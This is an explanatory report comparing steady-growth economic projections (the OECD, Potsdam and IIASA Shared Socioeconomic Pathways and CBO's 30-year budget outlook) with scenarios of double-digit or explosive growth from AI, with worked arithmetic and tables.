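# Long-range economic projections and scenarios of explosive growth from AI

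## Terms, arithmetic and the two kinds of growth path

Long-range economic projections estimate how much an economy will produce decades from now. Governments use them to judge whether they can sustain their debts and pay future pensions. Climate researchers use them to estimate how much carbon a richer world will emit and how much the resulting damage will cost. Some projections run ten years ahead, others to 2100. In nearly all of them, output per person grows by about 1 to 3 percent a year, at a rate that stays roughly constant or falls slowly. This pattern is known as steady growth.

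Some economists, and many people who work on AI, think that machines able to do most human work could instead raise growth to 10%, 30% or more a year within the same decades. Judging between the two views requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

### Output and where it comes from

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP excludes price changes, so it rises only when the economy produces more. GDP per person is a rough measure of average income. Gross world product is GDP for the whole planet. Total GDP growth is roughly growth in GDP per person plus population growth. Total and per-person growth can therefore differ by half a percentage point or more, which matters a good deal when growth is 2 percent a year but hardly at all when it is 30 percent.

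Most long-range projections rest on some version of one equation, the production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is real output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and other produced goods used in production. L is labor, usually measured in hours worked and adjusted for skill. The exponent α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. An increase of 1 percent in capital raises output by about α percent, and an increase of 1 percent in labor raises it by about 1−α percent. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. It rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines.

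The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. With α at 0.375, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 30 percent. Davidson (2021) explains the intuition in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If a fixed workforce keeps getting more machines, eventually all the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already run. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

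Growth accounting turns the equation into a sum. Output growth is approximately TFP growth, plus α times capital growth, plus (1−α) times labor growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this calculation every year. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, output grew 2.6 percent in 2025, capital 2.7 percent and labor 1.1 percent. Weighted by their shares of total costs, the two inputs together grew 1.7 percent, which implies an α of about 0.375. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of output growth (0.375 × 2.7) and labor about 0.7 (0.625 × 1.1), which leaves 0.9 points that neither input explains. The published figure for TFP growth is 0.8 percent, and the difference comes from rounding.

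TFP is a remainder, so it includes new technology, better management, the movement of workers to more productive firms, and anything else the measures of capital and labor miss. It also grows slowly. BLS puts its average growth since 1987 at 0.9 percent a year, and even in the strong period from 2000 to 2007 the average was only 1.3 percent.

Those small numbers largely determine long-run growth. In the standard model, investment comes out of output, so capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run. The sum above then implies that output per unit of labor grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 1−α. With the 2025 figures, that is 0.8 divided by 0.625, or about 1.3 percent a year. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes a model of this type at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress. The model's main inputs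 are the labor force, capital services and TFP.

The same formula also shows how fast TFP must grow to reach a given rate of output growth. If labor is constant, 10 percent growth in output requires TFP to rise by about 6 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent requires about 18 percent, some twenty times the average TFP growth since 1987. Models of acceleration reach such rates by letting machines do the work of labor, rather than by making slightly more optimistic assumptions about TFP.

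### Forecasts, baselines and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, while a projection is a possible future path that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. The definition of a projection comes from the glossary of the 2022 report on cutting emissions by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

A baseline projection is the single central path that an institution publishes and plans with. CBO (2026) describes its own as a picture of the budget and the economy if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. The agency does not intend the baseline as a prediction of budgetary outcomes, according to its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*. Congress needs a fixed baseline to measure the cost of a new bill, and one that already included a guess about whether the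 bill would pass could not serve that purpose.

However, the disclaimer applies only to legislation. CBO (2026) sets its economic projections to fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so the baseline's growth rate is a judgment about how the economy is likely to grow. It already includes some extra productivity from generative AI.

A scenario is a path worked out from "what if" assumptions, usually with no probability attached. The IPCC glossary states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The best-known set in climate research is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines with population and income figures to 2100, all of them paths of steady growth. Climate researchers use "baseline scenario" to mean the case they compare others against, which is often a world without new climate policy and is not necessarily the most likely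 case.

Some institutions go further and give a probability distribution, a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each. CBO's central figure for US growth in 2026 is 2.2 percent, and CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the true rate lands between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. The unlikely outcomes at the far ends of the distribution are called the tails. A bell curve fitted to those figures gives a year of 10 percent growth less than one chance in 100,000. That probability comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from measurement, and a different shape with the same middle could have a much fatter tail.

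How much the tail matters depends on whether a planner needs the median or the mean. The median is the outcome with half the probability on either side, and the mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability. If an economy has a nine-in-ten chance of growing at 2 percent a year for 50 years and a one-in-ten chance of growing at 10 percent, the median outcome is a 2.7-fold rise in output and the mean is a 14-fold rise. Most of the mean comes from the one-in-ten case, which an institution can leave out and still publish an excellent median.

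### From rates to levels

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at rate g for t years ends up (1+g)^t times its starting size. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1+g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives approximately the same answer. The first row below uses CBO's projection that US growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

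| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 2,600 times |

Income growing at 2.8 percent a year, a rate near the top of what official projections use, multiplies by about 12 in 90 years. At 30 percent, the same gain takes nine and a half years. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk magazine, the economist Matt Clancy similarly said that ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring about as much progress as 90 years at 2 percent.

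The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. Even becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. They also point out that growth would have to climb from today's rate, so it would need to be faster in the later years. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, the tenfold gain would require nearly 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

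Moll and Imas expect most people who go through this exercise to settle on lower growth rates than they would have named at first. That seems right, and the exercise is a useful check on anyone who says "15 percent" without compounding it over time. But it only checks a growth rate against people's intuitions about believable incomes. They formed those intuitions during a long period of steady growth, and the dispute is about whether that period will continue.

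### Fast, double-digit and explosive growth

Fast growth is 3 to 10 percent a year, and double-digit growth is 10 percent or more. Explosive growth is about 30 percent or more, roughly ten times today's world rate. This threshold comes from Davidson, who applied it to gross world product. Explosive growth is also double-digit growth, but a forecast of 12 percent is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 30 percent.

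Whole countries have grown at double-digit rates, but Davidson concedes that 30 percent growth has no precedent. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compilation of published estimates, quotes a comparison by the research group Epoch AI that puts the peak growth rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century at around 12 percent. Those economies were catching up with richer ones and could adopt technology that already existed.

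People on both sides of the debate tend to treat the different growth bands as one. Moll and Imas group several claims from the AI industry under the heading of double-digit growth. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, spoke of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* refers to 30 percent or more. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. After a decade, an economy growing at 12 percent a year would be about three times its starting size, while one that doubled every year would be about a thousand times its starting size. An argument that refutes annual doublings may therefore not rule out 12 percent growth. Moll and Imas think rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline,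 which would still be fast growth, at more than double CBO's figure.

Published estimates are also hard to compare directly because they often measure different things. In Cunningham's table, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for AI is 0.07 percentage points a year and the bank Goldman Sachs's is 1.5. Part of that gap arises because Acemoglu's number is for TFP and Goldman's is for output per worker. The same column lists 18 percent from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which is the growth rate of total output, including ordinary growth. Correcting for these differences would still leave most of the spread.

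### Two stories about one century

Davidson sorts long-run forecasts into two families. The "standard story" extends the pattern of the last 150 years, in which income per person in the leading economies grew very steadily at about 2 percent a year, though it allows for a slowdown or a rise to 4 percent. The "explosive growth story" is based on the last 10,000 years, in which the growth rate itself kept rising. Annual growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent but only about five centuries to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent.

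The evidence for the two stories is unequal, because output figures for 5000 BCE are reconstructions, while those for the twentieth century come from national accounts. Davidson therefore relies more on the standard story for the near future and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he projects. Based on the two trends alone, he neither rules out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expects it.

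Official institutions have in practice adopted the standard story. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI company staff and others, puts the typical baseline growth forecast of government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0 percent a year for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Governments still write budgets and set pension obligations despite this disagreement, and each such decision assumes, intentionally or not, that growth will fall in one part of that range.

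A planner also cannot compromise by treating an explosive path as the official one with some extra growth. An economy that grows at 1.7 percent a year from 2026 to 2100 ends the century about three and a half times its present size. If it grows at 30 percent a year for one decade and at 1.7 percent in every other year, it ends about 400 times its present size. The official and explosive paths cannot both be good guides to the same century. The open questions are whether official modelers have sound reasons for leaving out such a decade, and which plans would change if they included it.

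## The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their income projections to 2100

Climate researchers usually take their income projections from the SSPs. They use them to estimate both emissions and the harm from warming, which depends partly on how rich people are when it happens. In the fastest-growing of the five pathways, world income per person grows by only about 3 percent a year.

### What the pathways are for

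Researchers designed the SSPs to describe worlds that differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). They wrote a storyline for each world, and modelers then turned the storylines into figures for population, education and GDP.

SSP1, "Sustainability", is a cooperative world with good schools and clean technology, where cutting emissions and adapting to climate change are both fairly easy. In SSP3, "Regional Rivalry", countries trade and cooperate little, populations grow fast and incomes slowly, and both tasks are hard. SSP4, "Inequality", combines technologically advanced rich countries, which can cut emissions, with poor countries that lack the means to adapt. In SSP5, "Fossil-fueled Development", rapid growth gives people the money to adapt, but it runs on fossil fuels, so emissions are hard to cut. SSP2, "Middle of the Road",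 continues recent trends. The storylines leave out climate policy and climate damage so researchers can add a policy to any of the five worlds and measure what it changes.

The five pathways are therefore a sample of climate problems, and their spread of incomes is a by-product. Dellink writes in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, a paper on how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) models the pathways, that they do not cover the full spectrum of plausible economic projections. Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues (2017) describe a second set of projections, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *Future growth patterns of world regions*, and also acknowledge that growth could plausibly be higher or lower. Income and emissions are not closely tied either. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the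 teams preparing the newest emissions scenarios found similar emissions in versions of SSP3 and SSP5, the poorest and the richest worlds.

Yet Dellink also recommends the figures for "any quantitative analysis that relies on long-term economic baselines", which is hard to reconcile with the caveat. Climate researchers chose the five growth paths for climate reasons, and an analyst who uses them for another purpose may easily mistake the gap between the lowest and the highest for the range of possible outcomes.

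### How the OECD team builds a country's path

The OECD's ENV-Growth model covers more than 175 countries. For the first few years, it follows the short-term forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). After that, it projects each input to production separately and combines the inputs in an extended version of the production function introduced earlier.

The OECD team starts with labor. It takes each pathway's population by age, sex and education from demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, multiplies each age group by the share of its members who work or look for work, and subtracts the unemployed. In the projections, unemployment moves very slowly toward 2 percent in every country. Average years of schooling determine how productive each worker is, so a country can gain effective labor even while its workforce shrinks.

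Each year, 5 percent of the capital stock wears out and new investment adds to what remains. The share of GDP that a country invests moves gradually toward the level that would sustain the highest consumption in the long run.

Energy affects the income projections in two ways. Countries that use it more efficiently get more output from the same fuel, and countries that own oil and gas earn income from extraction until their reserves run down. Oil provided about 20 percent of Nigeria's GDP when the team built the model, and its contribution to growth falls sharply by mid-century in all five pathways. But for most countries, energy matters much less than capital, population and productivity.

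The last input is TFP. The team gives each country its own long-run frontier, the TFP level it could reach given its institutions and regulations. Every year the country closes part of the distance to it:

A(t) = A(t−1) × [F(t) / A(t−1)]^ρ

A is the country's TFP, F is its frontier, and ρ (rho) is the speed of convergence, which is higher for countries that trade more. Convergence speeds across the model's inputs range from 1 to 5 percent a year. The team chooses the growth rate of F for each pathway, with the highest in SSP5 and the lowest in SSP3.

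### Why growth in this model cannot keep accelerating

Suppose a country has half the TFP of its frontier, the frontier rises by 1 percent a year, and ρ is 0.03. In the first year the ratio in brackets is 2.02. Raised to the power 0.03, this is 1.021, so TFP grows by 2.1 percent. The next year the gap is slightly smaller, so TFP grows slightly more slowly. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with faster frontier growth and with faster convergence. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

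| Year | Frontier grows 1%, ρ = 0.03 | Frontier grows 2%, ρ = 0.03 | Frontier grows 1%, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 26 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 51 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In every column, growth falls toward the frontier's growth rate. Faster convergence moves some growth earlier and leaves less for later. Faster frontier growth raises the rate permanently, but the modelers still set that rate as a constant, so it does not depend on how rich the world becomes or how many researchers it employs.

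Extra capital cannot make growth accelerate either, because of diminishing returns. If capital's exponent is one-third, a country that permanently doubles the share of output it invests ends up with about 41 percent more output per worker than it would otherwise have had. Its growth rate rises during the transition and then returns to its previous level.

Growth can still speed up for a few decades in poor countries, as it does in Tanzania, because capital is scarce and new investment earns high returns. Then capital becomes more abundant, the productivity gap narrows, and growth slows again. Dellink finds this hump-shaped pattern of catch-up growth in most developing countries.

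Sustained acceleration needs a feedback loop in which higher output funds research or something else that raises productivity growth further. Some modelers build feedback into long-run projections. In *Enhancing integrated analysis of national and global goal pursuit*, productivity depends on research spending, education, health, the quality of government and several other drivers, and influences them in return. The paper describes such work as limited so far, and notes that assuming a growth rate from outside the model is good enough for many specialized purposes. Comparing climate policies across the five fixed pathways is probably one of them.

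### The Potsdam and IIASA methods, and the numbers

The Potsdam team uses the basic production function for 32 world regions and publishes its main assumptions. Frontier TFP grows by 0.7 percent a year in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4. The team halved that rate to 0.35 percent for SSP3 and raised it by half to 1.05 percent for SSP5. The long-run capital exponent, α, is 0.25 in SSP3, 0.35 in SSP1 and SSP2, and 0.45 in SSP5. Each year of schooling raises labor productivity by a set amount, which is larger for the first four years than for later ones. A workforce with an average of 16 years of schooling counts as 4.4 times its actual size.

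IIASA's team relies more on statistical estimation. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, divide workers into two age groups and four education groups. Each country's productivity depends on the education and age of its workers and on its distance from the technological frontier. They estimate the strength of these effects using data from 171 countries between 1970 and 2019, and their projections assume that the same relationships will continue to hold.

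The Potsdam results for 2010 to 2100 are as follows, with incomes in 2005 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

| Pathway | World growth per person, per year | High-income countries | Low-income countries | World income per person in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.1% | $77,000 |
| SSP2 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 3.5% | $63,000 |
| SSP3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | $24,000 |
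| SSP4 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% | $46,000 |
| SSP5 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | $120,000 |

Dellink's original OECD projections have a wider range at the high end. World income per person rises 16-fold in SSP5, to more than $150,000, or about 3.1 percent a year, and nearly triples in SSP3.

The column for high-income countries is the most relevant comparison for AI forecasts because new technology normally reaches those countries first. Their incomes grow by 0.6 to 1.6 percent a year, less than the roughly 2 percent that leading economies averaged over the past 150 years. Growth in rich countries slows even in SSP5, the pathway of rapid technological progress. World growth reaches 2.8 percent in that pathway because poorer countries, where most people live, catch up.

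The rich countries' rates also follow almost directly from the assumptions. The long-run formula given earlier, TFP growth divided by 1−α, gives 1.9 percent for SSP5 (1.05 divided by 0.55), 1.1 percent for SSP2 and about 0.5 percent for SSP3. The Potsdam figures for high-income countries between 2040 and 2100 are slightly lower, at 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 percent, partly because a shrinking share of their people are of working age. For rich countries to grow at 10 percent a year under SSP5's assumptions about capital, frontier TFP would have to rise by 5.5 percent a year, more than five times the highest rate the team considered.

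To test how sensitive their results are, Leimbach and colleagues varied six parameters, including the growth of the technological leader, by what they call relatively large amounts. No test changed the ranking of the pathways or moved the world into "another growth mode", and they took this as a sign that the projections are robust. That is a fair conclusion about the parameters they varied, but it is not evidence against explosive growth, because none of those changes could have produced it.

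### What the 2024 and 2025 revisions changed

By 2023 the original projections were a decade old, and the world had been through a pandemic, a war in Ukraine and large swings in natural resource prices. *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024) revised the OECD projections using new population and education projections from IIASA, new price comparisons between countries, and official forecasts to 2028. It also improved the rule for how investment converges. The storylines did not change, and the method changed little. OECD staff made the projections without consulting the member countries, so they carry no official endorsement.

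The current version of the data dates from May 2025. Researchers download it from IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025), the page of the public SSP database that credits the GDP projections to Dellink's team.

The new version of the pathways has larger populations and somewhat lower incomes. Hausfather finds that in most pathways, income per person in 2100 is about 10 to 25 percent lower than in the old version, with little change in SSP3 and SSP4. Over 75 years, a reduction of that size lowers annual growth by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. In SSP2, income per person is lower because total GDP is about the same but the population is a billion larger, at 9.9 billion. In SSP1 and SSP5, the modelers also lowered total GDP.

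IIASA's economists also revised their separate projections downward in all five pathways. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann give three connected reasons: education improves more slowly in the new population projections, productivity gains are smaller and come later, and poorer countries with less-educated workforces catch up more slowly.

While AI companies were talking about double-digit growth, the SSP modelers lowered their growth projections. They used different evidence from the companies, updating their figures with recent GDP data, short-term forecasts and school enrollment. An update based on these will show an acceleration only after it has started.

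### Critics who think the pathways are too optimistic

Some researchers argue that even the modest growth in the SSPs is too fast. In *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*, Burgess, Langendorf and Moyer (2023) started from the historical pattern that a region's growth rate first rises and then falls, over many decades, as the region gets richer. They fitted an equation to that pattern and projected it forward, and also ran International Futures, a large model that links the economy to population, energy and other systems. Both methods gave slow growth and slow catch-up by poorer regions, similar to SSP4. They concluded that SSP4 might be the best case for the century's growth, although researchers had treated it as one of the bad scenarios.

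Burgess and colleagues also tested their equation on past data. With data from 1980, it would have given roughly the same projections for 2100 as it does today, and it would have predicted growth in the 2010s better than the IMF's short-term forecasts did. Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic about the poorest countries.

That is a respectable record, but the 2010s were a decade of slow growth in much of the world, which favors an equation with a slowdown built in. Growth in the test period also followed much the same pattern as before, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the equation would be if that pattern broke. International Futures is not fully independent support either, because its central path generally behaves like SSP3 or SSP4 on economic growth, according to *Modeling transformational policy pathways on low growth and negative growth scenarios*.

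The critics have a stronger case on convergence. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that the pathways omit major disruptions to growth and assume poor countries will catch up, contrary to the economic history of the developing world. In Dellink's original figures for SSP2, which is supposed to continue current trends, inequality between countries on the Gini index (where 0 means perfect equality) falls from 0.64 at the start of the projection to 0.15 by 2100. When the Potsdam team checked its own projections against established facts about growth, SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5 conflicted with the finding that there is no general tendency for the world's poor countries to catch up.

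The world in these projections is still richer and more equal than today's, Burgess said in the university's press release, *Study suggests 21st century economic growth will be slower than expected* (2023). But governments that expect to outgrow their debts may not be able to, and poor countries may need more outside help to adapt to warming.

If these critics are right, world income per person will grow at closer to 1 percent a year than 3 percent this century. This matters mainly for the lower half of the SSP range. Their evidence comes from economies in which people did nearly all the work, so it cannot establish what would happen if machines took over much of it.

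### Digitalization and AI

The SSP storylines discuss technology mostly as it affects energy. In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025), Fan, Wilson and colleagues found only one explicit reference to digital technology in the storylines, a brief one in SSP5 in connection with global institutions. They call this a "remarkable omission", and it extends to the thousands of SSP-based scenarios that the IPCC reviewed for its 2022 report.

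To fill the gap, they measured digitalization with a United Nations index that combines telecommunications infrastructure, education and online public services. They used data for 62 countries from 2003 to 2020 to estimate how the index depends on GDP per person, research spending and population, then applied the result to each pathway up to 2050. Projected digitalization is highest in SSP5 and lowest in SSP3. In SSP3, 45 percent of the people in the sample live in countries with low or very low levels, compared with about 5 percent in SSP5.

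The extension calculates digitalization from GDP but does not let digitalization affect GDP, so it leaves every SSP income projection unchanged. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology can also raise productivity and growth, and that their method does not capture this feedback. They add that breakthroughs in AI could bring sudden change that smooth projections from past data would miss. In their view, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might require an entirely new set of scenarios.

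A year earlier, some of the same researchers had argued in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues, 2024) that scenario builders need to include AI because it could affect every driver in the SSPs. AI could also quickly make today's scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where several of the researchers work.

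So far the warning has had little visible effect on the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment, which Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* expects in 2028 or 2029. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design of seven new emissions scenarios for climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They write that other storylines could have served as the basis. The modeling teams kept the SSPs because these were ready to use, came with detailed numbers and fitted the schedule. According to Hausfather, four of the seven scenarios use SSP2, and the other three use SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5, one each. Their income figures come from the 2024 update, which kept the old storylines and nearly all of the method. The new scenarios therefore assume the same kind of steady growth as the earlier ones.

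Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the seven scenarios. They explain that doing so would require subjective judgments on which the field does not agree, and they acknowledge that the future could fall outside the scenarios' range. A planner cannot tell from this whether they consider much faster growth a remote possibility or did not consider it.

AI could still enter the assessment through scenarios that modeling teams submit. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites teams to add scenarios to a database that the IPCC's authors can use. (The IAMC is the association of research groups that run such models.) The topics highlighted in the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* include social and economic paths that depart from current trends, which would cover an AI boom, although the list does not name AI. At least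 one group is working on the subject. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* draws on workshops and surveys with experts from universities, campaign groups and the technology industry. The submission deadline for the first draft of the IPCC's chapter on emissions scenarios was September 29, 2026. The chapter's authors will consider later submissions for the second draft, in 2027, but do not promise to include them.

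## US budget and Social Security projections over 30 and 75 years

The SSP modelers publish five paths without saying which is most likely, but governments that borrow money and promise pensions need a single central path. In the United States, CBO projects the economy and the federal budget 30 years ahead. The trustees of Social Security, the public pension and disability program, look 75 years ahead, to 2100. Both discuss AI in their 2026 reports, and both still expect long-run growth of less than 2 percent a year.

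### How CBO builds its growth path

For the long run, CBO projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. It uses a separate model for recessions and booms, which matter mainly in the first few years. Betz describes the potential-output model as "Solow-type", after the economist Robert Solow. The model is a version of the production function from the first section, with TFP growth set outside it.

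CBO projects that the labor force will grow slowly. It expects the US population to grow by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier, according to *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). In the projection, the share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 as the population ages.

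Capital grows through investment, and CBO expects business investment to grow faster than potential output throughout the coming decade. Government borrowing reduces private investment because savers who buy Treasury bonds have less to put into buildings or software. In 2024, CBO estimated that each new dollar of federal borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*. The model therefore has a feedback loop that slows growth, in which more debt leads to less capital and lower output, which makes the debt larger relative to the economy.

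CBO projects TFP growth by starting with a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years, then adding the effects of any policy or economic change that departs significantly from those years. Betz cites a 2025 tax and spending bill, whose tax incentives for research raise TFP and whose immigration rules lower it by reducing the number of scientists and engineers. Such adjustments are usually small. CBO estimates that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034.

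An average over 25 years responds slowly to a sudden change. If TFP grew by 1.1 percent a year for 20 years and then by 6 percent a year for five, roughly what output growth of 10 percent requires, an equally weighted average would be about 2.1 percent, only one percentage point higher than before the boom. CBO's staff could add the rest of the increase as an adjustment, so the treatment of AI depends mostly on their judgment.

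### The February 2026 projections

The growth rate of 1.8 percent a year for 2027 to 2036, used in the first section, comes from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). CBO projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030, slowing to 1.8 percent after that because output per worker will rise more slowly.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) builds on CBO's numbers and puts average total factor productivity (TFP) growth in nonfarm business at 1.1 percent a year over the full 30 years. TFP growth excludes the gains in output per hour that come from giving workers more capital. Nonfarm business is about 75 percent of the economy, so its TFP growth directly adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth. The rest of GDP growth comes from additional capital and a slowly growing workforce.

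The budget figures below come from the American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*. All are percentages of GDP, and "debt" means federal debt held by the public.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Deficit | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 101 |
| 2036 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 120 |
| 2046 | 18.3 | 26.0 | 7.7 | 144 |
| 2056 | 18.8 | 27.9 | 9.1 | 175 |

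Interest accounts for most of the rise in spending. It grows from 3.3 to 6.9 percent of GDP, and by 2048 the government spends more on interest than on Social Security.

The debt figures also imply how much growth CBO expects. CBO projects debt of $167.5 trillion in 2056, or 175 percent of GDP, so GDP would be about $96 trillion, three times its 2026 level. GDP would therefore grow 3.7 percent a year in current dollars, or about 1.7 percent after subtracting 2 percent inflation. At that rate, the real economy would be only about two-thirds larger in 2056 than in 2026.

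The debt projection is less stable than the growth projection. In March 2025, CBO projected that debt would reach 156 percent of GDP in 2055, and in February 2026 it projected 172 percent for the same year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* notes that CBO finished the February projection before the Supreme Court ruled against many of the administration's tariffs, so the projection includes revenue from tariffs that the court found illegal.

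### How AI enters CBO's numbers

CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its projection of TFP growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade to account for AI, according to Dynan and colleagues. Bove reports that this makes output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI. The gain is worth about $460 billion on CBO's figures for that year.

The two numbers are consistent. Over ten years, the extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raise TFP in nonfarm business by about 1 percent. Since that sector is three-quarters of the economy, this raises GDP by about 0.75 percent directly, and the investment that follows higher productivity can account for the rest.

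This adjustment is large compared with CBO's others, with about eight times the effect of the $500 billion infrastructure program. But it contributes only about 0.1 percentage points of the 1.8 percent growth rate. A forecaster who expected AI to bring 10 percent growth would need an adjustment more than 80 times as large.

In a brief published explanation, CBO (2026) says it expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI. It lists this among several influences that partly offset one another, including slow growth in the labor supply. In its January report, CBO had already listed AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, along with the effects of the 2025 tax and spending law on investment and work. Bove notes that CBO also counts growth from AI among the key uncertainties in its forecast.

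CBO has not published an estimate of AI's effect on growth after 2036. If the extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth stopped then, output in 2056 would still be about 1 percent higher than without AI. If they continued through 2056, it would be about 3 percent higher. Both increases are smaller than two ordinary years of economic growth.

CBO's earlier report *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, from December 2024, discusses AI in more general terms. The House Budget Committee, which commissioned it, called it a qualitative analysis. The report describes how AI could affect growth, jobs, wages and the distribution of income. It describes the size, timing and even the direction of the effects on federal revenue and spending as uncertain.

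The same report compares AI's potential to transform society with that of the steam engine and electrification. A technology can transform society without raising the long-run growth rate, so this comparison can be consistent with an adjustment of 0.1 points. The economist Charles Jones, whose work Dynan and colleagues cite, shows that growth stayed steady over the past 150 years as several major technologies arrived. On that reading, electrification helped keep growth at 2 percent, and the 25-year average already includes the contribution of the computer and the internet, so CBO needs to add only what AI contributes beyond what earlier technologies did.

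Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, said in July 2026 that he would include a bigger boost than CBO's 0.1 points if he were writing a forecast himself, though he doubted that anybody could know the right number, Columbia Gorge News reported. The scenarios he built with Dynan and Sheiner add between 0.5 and 1 point to annual TFP growth beyond what CBO includes.

The administration expects faster growth than CBO does, at 3.0 percent a year over the 11-year budget window, according to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026). By the end of that window, the economy would be about 13 percent larger than CBO projects. That difference matters a great deal for the budget, although 3 percent is only at the low end of what counts as fast growth.

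### CBO's alternative scenarios

CBO also publishes scenarios that change one long-run assumption at a time. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* (2025) has eight, six about the economy and two about the budget. Recent sets include a case in which TFP grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline.

An extra half-point of TFP growth lowers projected debt after 30 years by 42 to 44 percent of GDP in each edition. In the 2023 edition, debt reached 181 percent of GDP in the baseline, 137 percent with faster TFP growth and 228 percent with slower growth. The 2024 edition had 166, 124 and 211 percent. For 2025, The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) gives 156 percent in the baseline and 113 percent with faster growth. Even with faster growth, debt ends up higher than it is today because the baseline deficits are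 so large.

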